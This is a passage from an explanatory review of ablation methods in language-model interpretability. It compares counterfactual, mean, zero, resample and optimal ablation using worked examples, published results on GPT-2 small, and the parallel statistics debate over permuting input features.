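Later work has kept the benchmark's counterfactual test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Some of the best results came from averaging the scores of several methods, and others from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign across samples of prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses counterfactual ablation to compare its attribution method with earlier ones on the benchmark. None of these comparisons shows whether the same methods would do best under mean or optimal ablation.

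### Reading a score without its method

Suppose researchers report that a circuit is 40% faithful, and the intact model has a margin of 4. If they used mean ablation and the fully ablated model has a margin of 0, the circuit's margin is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and it usually gives the right answer. If they used the benchmark's formula with prompts that fully reverse the answer, the fully ablated model has a margin of −4. The circuit's margin is then −4 + 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, and it usually gives the wrong answer.

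A high score is also ambiguous, because the circuit gets credit for any useful information that the replacement values preserve. If the ablation method isn't reported, a faithfulness score shows only that the circuit kept that share of performance under some replacement. That isn't enough to conclude that a high-scoring circuit is sufficient by itself or that a low-scoring one is wrong.

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to say which task they expect the circuit to perform. It would also help to report the fully ablated model's score, because that is where the scale starts. In the sports task, this score was 33% with averages and 0% with another player's values. From the 0%, a reader who knew nothing else about the replacement prompts could tell that the second test supplied wrong answers.

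## Is it fair to measure importance by misleading the model?

Whether damage from a misleading value should count towards a component's importance depends on what researchers want to measure. Li and Janson want to know how much the model needs the component's information, so they treat damage from inserted information as measurement error. Other researchers want to know what a component represents, so they insert information on purpose and check whether the model's answer changes as they predicted.

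### The best performance possible without the component

Li and Janson define a component's importance by the best performance the model could achieve on a task without it. The rest of the model stays fixed, and the replacement value carries no information about the prompt, as in any total ablation. They use the best performance because any further damage from a total ablation must come from spoofing.

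To find the best replacement, let g(a) be the average loss over the task when the same value a replaces the component's output on every prompt:

g(a) = average over prompts x of loss(M(x, a), M(x))

Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g(a) as small as possible. The intact model has a loss of zero by this measure, so g(a*) is the ablation gap. No total ablation can have a smaller gap, for the following reasons:

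1. A total ablation inserts a value A that may be fixed or random but is independent of the prompt.
2. Take only the runs in which A has some particular value a. Because A is independent of the prompt, the prompts in these runs are an ordinary sample from the task, and their average loss is g(a).
3. a* minimises g, so g(a) is at least g(a*), whichever value a we picked.
4. The gap is the average of g(A) over all the values that A takes. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is also at least g(a*).

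The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement value depends on the prompt, so the second step fails. Suppose the right answer is "John" or "Mary" equally often, and the model relies entirely on one head to give the right name a probability of 0.9. If the counterfactual prompts swap the names, every "John" prompt receives a "Mary" value and vice versa, and the loss is 1.76 each time. If they change the place but keep the answer, every prompt receives a value for the right name, and the loss is zero. A constant that made the model give each name a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.37 on every prompt. Counterfactual ablation can therefore do more or less damage than the best constant.

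On IOI, counterfactual ablation had a larger effect on average. The table gives the average gap, measured by KL divergence, over the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

| Ablation | Average gap | Multiple of the optimal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 17 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 16 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 12 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 12 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 8 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 1 |

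At the median component, the counterfactual gap was 1.1 times the optimal gap, so the two methods nearly agree for many components. The eightfold difference in the averages must come mostly from the other components, and probably from a few with large gaps. Missing information can't explain that difference, since the optimal constant carries no information about the prompt and does less damage. Counterfactual ablation therefore seems to measure the effect of deletion better for typical components than for those with the largest gaps.

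### What a fitted constant can hide

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring in mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. The constant is the same on every prompt, so it can't supply the answer, but it might cause other components to work out the answer from the prompt when they normally wouldn't. The gap would then be small even though the model usually relies on the ablated component.

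Li and Janson think this is unlikely for a complex task, because a network with many unused mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, since they show that the model has some spare capacity on IOI, one of the tasks they used. It is also debatable whether using such mechanisms is an error. Their definition refers to the best performance the model could have achieved, which allows for help from an unused mechanism, whereas a measure of what the component contributes in normal use would exclude that help.

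They also concede that some spoofing remains. If a component usually conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that makes the model hedge. In the example with two names, suppose the later layers treat every possible value as either "John" or "Mary". Any constant then gives a loss of zero on half the prompts and 1.76 on the other half, an average of 0.88. True hedging would give 0.37, so more than half of the optimal gap would still come from spoofing. Resample ablation would also average 0.88, so optimal ablation would have no advantage over it.

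The fitted constant also depends on how it is trained. Gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best value, which makes the component look more important than it should. When Mueller and colleagues included optimal ablation in their benchmark, they trained each constant for up to 1,000 steps and stopped early if the loss had not improved for 150. They also minimised the ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards correct predictions rather than agreement with the intact model. Two studies that report "optimal ablation" can therefore have fitted their constants to different objectives.

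Importance has no agreed definition. Li and Janson describe it as a summary of many causal effects, and accept that there may be no rigorous way to show that one summary is correct. They defend theirs partly because it is useful for finding circuits and locating facts.

Some recent work uses nearly the opposite standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weight matrices into smaller parts and calls a part unimportant on a given prompt only if ablating it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests this by multiplying each supposedly unimportant part by a number between 0 and 1. Trying every combination would take too many runs, so it tries random ones and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

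This stricter test can reveal parts that cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the pair appears unimportant, but removing only the first lowers the margin by 3. An adversarial search would find that case, while a single ablation of both parts would miss it. The test isn't counterfactual ablation, because it scales down what the parts do on the current prompt and uses nothing from another prompt. But it counts damage that a less harmful replacement would have avoided, which Li and Janson's definition excludes. A worst-case test makes sense for checking a claim that certain parts can be ignored, and a best-case test for measuring how much the model would lose without them.

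### Testing what a component represents

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) distinguishes two lines of work that test explanations of a model by changing its internal values. One applies causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer. The other, which Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, uses interchange interventions to check whether a network follows a proposed causal model.

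Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one component holds the sum of the first two. On 1 + 2 + 3, the network answers 6. We replace the component's output with its output on 4 + 5 + 6. If our explanation is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12. If the component holds only the first number, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Zero ablation would probably produce a wrong answer in either case, so we couldn't use it to decide between the two explanations.

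Inserting information is acceptable in this kind of experiment because the prediction depends on what the replacement inserts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of runs in which the network gives the answer that the explanation predicts. Ordinary accuracy would count both 12 and 9 as errors and lose the distinction between them. Misleading the model is therefore better justified when researchers record which answer it gives than when they treat the size of an accuracy drop as a measure of importance.

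Causal scrubbing, the Redwood Research method that gave the rationale for resampling, instead resamples in a way that Asiaee describes as behaviour-preserving. The replacement value comes from a prompt that the explanation treats as equivalent, so if the explanation is correct, the output shouldn't change. In the addition example, we could take the component's output from 2 + 1 + 8, where the first two numbers also add up to 3. The network should still answer 6. If it doesn't, the component carries something that the explanation left out, such as the order of the numbers. A drop in accuracy here is evidence against the explanation rather than a measure of the component's importance.

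Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual prompts over zero and mean ablation, mainly because an experimenter can change one fact and keep the others fixed. They also say that values from another prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal states. This second reason is most convincing for the component's own value, because the component produces that value on a real prompt. It may never produce zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls an arbitrary value even though its main experiments use it. However, the combination of the new value with the rest of the network can still be abnormal, and Li and Janson object that this happens with almost any replacement.

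Li and Janson also outline how optimal ablation could test what a component represents. Instead of one constant, a researcher would fit a few, say two, and use whichever gives the lower loss on each prompt. If two constants work as well as the component's real outputs, the component may only sort prompts into two classes. In the example with John and Mary, each name would have its own constant. This would test what the component represents without deliberately giving the model a wrong answer, but it would not show that switching between the constants changes the answer as predicted.

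### Answers that change for the wrong reason

An answer that changes as predicted is good evidence, but the model may not normally use the mechanism that produced it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers replace only one direction in a component's output. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far each output extends along it, then

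patched output = original output + (p from the other prompt − p from the original prompt) × v

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (−1, 0) on a prompt about the Colosseum and (1, 0) on one about the Eiffel Tower. The first number doesn't affect the later layers. The second would if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on both prompts, so the component has no effect on the answer.

Now we choose the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The two outputs have components −0.71 and 0.71 along v, a difference of 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1) to the Colosseum output, giving (0, 1). The second number was 0 in both original outputs and is now 1. If that makes the later layers favour "Paris", the patch changes the answer as we would expect for a component that stores the landmark's city, even though replacing the whole output with (1, 0) would not have changed the answer.

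Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on IOI. It seemed to encode the positions of the names but belonged to an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to the task. They found it with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose replacement changes the answer as predicted. With the same method, they found another direction for this information, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it, so the method isn't always misleading. Makelov and colleagues suggest that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

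*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how often these cases arise in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move a network's internal values away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate hidden pathways and still appear to confirm the explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds that we can't directly check which kind of shift occurs in a real network, because we don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

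The same problem affects optimal ablation, which also searches for a value that produces a particular result. The search can find a value that the component never outputs, which can activate a mechanism that the model otherwise never uses. Counterfactual ablation of a whole component involves no such search because the value comes from a prompt chosen beforehand. This makes an accidental success less likely, although the value may still activate an unusual pathway when combined with the rest of the clean run.

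### Is mean ablation a cheap form of resampling?

If misleading a model is unfair, one compromise is to average over many misleading values. In an online discussion of ablation methods, one participant asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Another replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods only overwrite values, and that it biases the model towards a particular corrupt output. The first participant then explained that they meant averaging the model's output over all the corrupted prompts.

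Mean ablation averages the component's values and runs the model once, which gives M(x, average of A). Running the model with each value and averaging the outputs is a different calculation, which gives the average of M(x, A). The two agree if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output.

Suppose the rest of the model contributes 1 to the margin between two answers, and the component's value adds 2 or −2 equally often. Those values average 0, so mean ablation leaves a margin of 1 and gives the right answer a probability of 73%. Running the model with each value separately gives probabilities of 95% and 27%, which average 61%. Mean ablation is a poor substitute for averaging the outputs here, because no single run has the average value. But averaging the outputs doesn't remove the misleading effect either, since the model still favors the wrong answer in half of the runs.

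The first participant also suggested that a sufficiently clear question has one correct kind of ablation, such as zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and the other agreed. On that view, an ablation method is unfair only when it is used to answer a question that calls for a different method.

### The dispute over permuting input features

Statisticians have had a similar debate over the inputs to predictive models. Li and Janson cite Breiman (2001) and Janzing and colleagues (2019) among those who replace an input feature with a random draw from its overall distribution, regardless of the other features. Strobl and colleagues (2008) instead drew the replacement from values that are likely given the other features. Ignoring the other features can produce impossible combinations, such as a tiny flat with ten rooms, and the model's prediction for such a flat may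 mean little.

The conditional draw avoids this, but it can make a feature the model relies on look unimportant. Suppose a model predicts house prices from the number of rooms alone, and the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.9 with floor area. In units where the variance of rooms and their coefficient are both 1, an ordinary random draw raises the squared error by 2. If we draw only from houses with the same floor area, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the error rises by only 0.38. The model uses the number of rooms in the same way in both tests, but the conditional draw measures only the dependence that remains once we know the floor area, rather than all of it.

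Others would also refit the model. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) reports that Hooker, Mentch and a co-author concluded in 2021 that permuting a feature without refitting the model gives misleading results. Lei and colleagues (2018) left the feature out and refitted the model. In the house example, a model refitted without the number of rooms would use floor area instead and predict prices almost as well. This would show that the number of rooms adds little to the other available data, though the original model may still rely heavily on it.

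*Deletion Is Not Substitution* says that researchers in interpretability and statistics have independently concluded that removing a part overstates its importance. This is too general for neural networks. Inserted information can make a component look more important than it is, while self-repair and redundancy can make it look less important, and sometimes both happen in the same experiment.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected to unfamiliar replacement values because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On an input unlike anything in training, the prediction may depend on the random starting weights instead. Earlier critics had raised a different objection, that a drop in performance might come from the strangeness of the input rather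 than from the missing information. Hase and colleagues replied that for a single trained model the cause is unambiguous, because the experimenter replaced some features and the prediction changed.

Their example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, an experimenter replaces it with a special mask token. The importance of every word then depends on the model's prediction for this token, which never appeared in the classification training.

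Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa on two text-classification datasets, removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the attention layers or replaced them with the mask token. For BERT on one dataset, replacing the word embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. The most natural-looking method, which used a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words and averaged the predictions, regularly gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

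They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the model. But a plausible word can also be evidence for the wrong class, as when "good" replaces "dull". The poor result for plausible words may therefore be partly due to misleading information, which would make it similar to the results for resampling in language models.

To remedy this, they showed the model inputs with missing words during training. This lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences between the replacement methods, which suggests that those differences came mainly from how the models had been trained. Importance scores under random search fell by up to 24 points on one common measure, the drop in the model's confidence after removing the words that seem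 most important.

Dropout applies the same remedy to internal components, but it would change the model under study. The conditional draw is also hard to adapt, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value. A draw consistent with all of them would almost reproduce the original value and show no effect. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by holding the prompt's wording fixed instead of the other neurons' values.

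### Which components gain from each method

A measure could also be unfair if it gave more credit to components that write the answer than to components that do the same work on every prompt. Suppose the answer is "John" on half the prompts and "Mary" on the other half. Component A contributes 3 when the answer is "John" and −3 when it is "Mary", while component B contributes 3 on every prompt. The table shows the average squared change in each component's contribution.

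| Replacement | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 9 |
| Mean | 9 | 0 |
| Random prompt | 18 | 0 |
| Prompt with the other answer | 36 | 0 |

Only zero ablation gives component B a nonzero score. Optimal ablation also gives it a score of zero, because the best constant is the value that B already outputs. Using an uninformative constant therefore doesn't make a measure fairer to components that do the same work on every prompt. Li and Janson deliberately exclude this work from their definition, because a constant output carries no information about which prompt the model is reading.

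Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, built a measure from this contrast. For each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, they replaced the output at the last position of the prompt, once with zeros and once with its value on another prompt. They chose the other prompt to have a similar clean margin and similar direct effects from each layer. They scored each replacement by the average squared change in the margin, divided by twice the variance of the clean margins. Their measure is the score for swapping in the other prompt's output minus the score for zeros, so it is positive when wrong content changes the margin more than no output does.

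On a test of factual recall with 500 pairs of prompts, the first MLP layer ranked 1st of the 24 layers by swapping but 9th by zero ablation. In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the layer's value with its value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th place among the model's predictions. Over all the pairs, swapping this layer's value lowered the score 2.31 times as much as zero ablation did.

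A ratio of about 2 isn't surprising for a component like A, since random replacement produces, on average, twice the squared change in its contribution that zeroing does. Guo and colleagues also compared swapping with mean ablation and again found a positive difference, but this is weak confirmation because, in a linear model, a random swap does more damage than mean ablation for any component whose contribution varies.

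Counterfactual ablation favours components that carry whatever differs between the prompts, even those far from the output, such as the first MLP layer. In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the subject of the sentence ("Yahoo! Tech") and the relation ("is owned by") separately. The first MLP layer had a swap score of 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The score of an attention layer near the end depended more on the subject, falling from 0.067 when both differed to 0.014 when only the relation did. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower a layer's rank by choosing what the prompts share.

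The order also depends on the task. On IOI, zero-ablating the first MLP layer did more damage than swapping it, and the largest positive differences moved to late attention layers. It is therefore risky to call a component important in general based on either method.

Guo and colleagues compared the usefulness of the two rankings for factual recall by keeping each ranking's top two layers in turn and setting the other 22 to zero. The model retained 70.0% accuracy and 78.5% of the clean logit difference with the two layers chosen by swapping, compared with 57.4% and 26.4% with the two chosen by zero ablation. Because the test used zeros, this is good evidence that the swap ranking wasn't only an effect of misleading the model. However, the test covers one task and one circuit size, and the first MLP layer might matter for reasons other than the content it carries.

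### Do rankings survive a change of method?

If two methods rank components in the same order, the choice between them matters less for finding the important ones. In Li and Janson's results on IOI, the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for mean and 0.907 for optimal ablation. If the gaps followed a joint normal distribution after rescaling, two components picked at random would be in the same order as under counterfactual ablation about 71% of the time for zero, 82% for mean and 87% for optimal ablation, compared with 50% by chance.

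Li and Janson interpret the 0.907 correlation as a sign that counterfactual and optimal ablation both come close to isolating the effect of deletion. The correlation may also arise because both methods exclude outputs that stay the same across the task, while zero ablation includes them. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right, because they may share an error. The counterfactual prompts here did not have the clean prompt's other name as their answer, so the correlations could be lower with prompts that deliberately reverse the answer.

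A correlation over all 156 components can also hide disagreement about the few that researchers care about. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search for the backup heads on IOI with other replacement values. Ranking heads by single ablations scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grew once the name movers were removed scored 0.941 to 0.974 across all four. The choice of replacement value therefore mattered less for finding backup heads than whether the name movers were also removed.

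The ablation method can also change which search technique looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* compared several techniques for finding the internal variables behind a model's output. Some gradient-based techniques did well when the other variables were set to counterfactual values, but much worse when they were set to zero. The paper's own technique did well in both tests, but it was trained separately for each, so this doesn't show that one ranking of the variables works for both.

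Conclusions about large groups of components can depend less on the ablation method. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues found that counterfactual ablation of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. They report similar results with mean and zero ablation, so the evidence that related tasks share neurons doesn't seem to depend on misleading the model.
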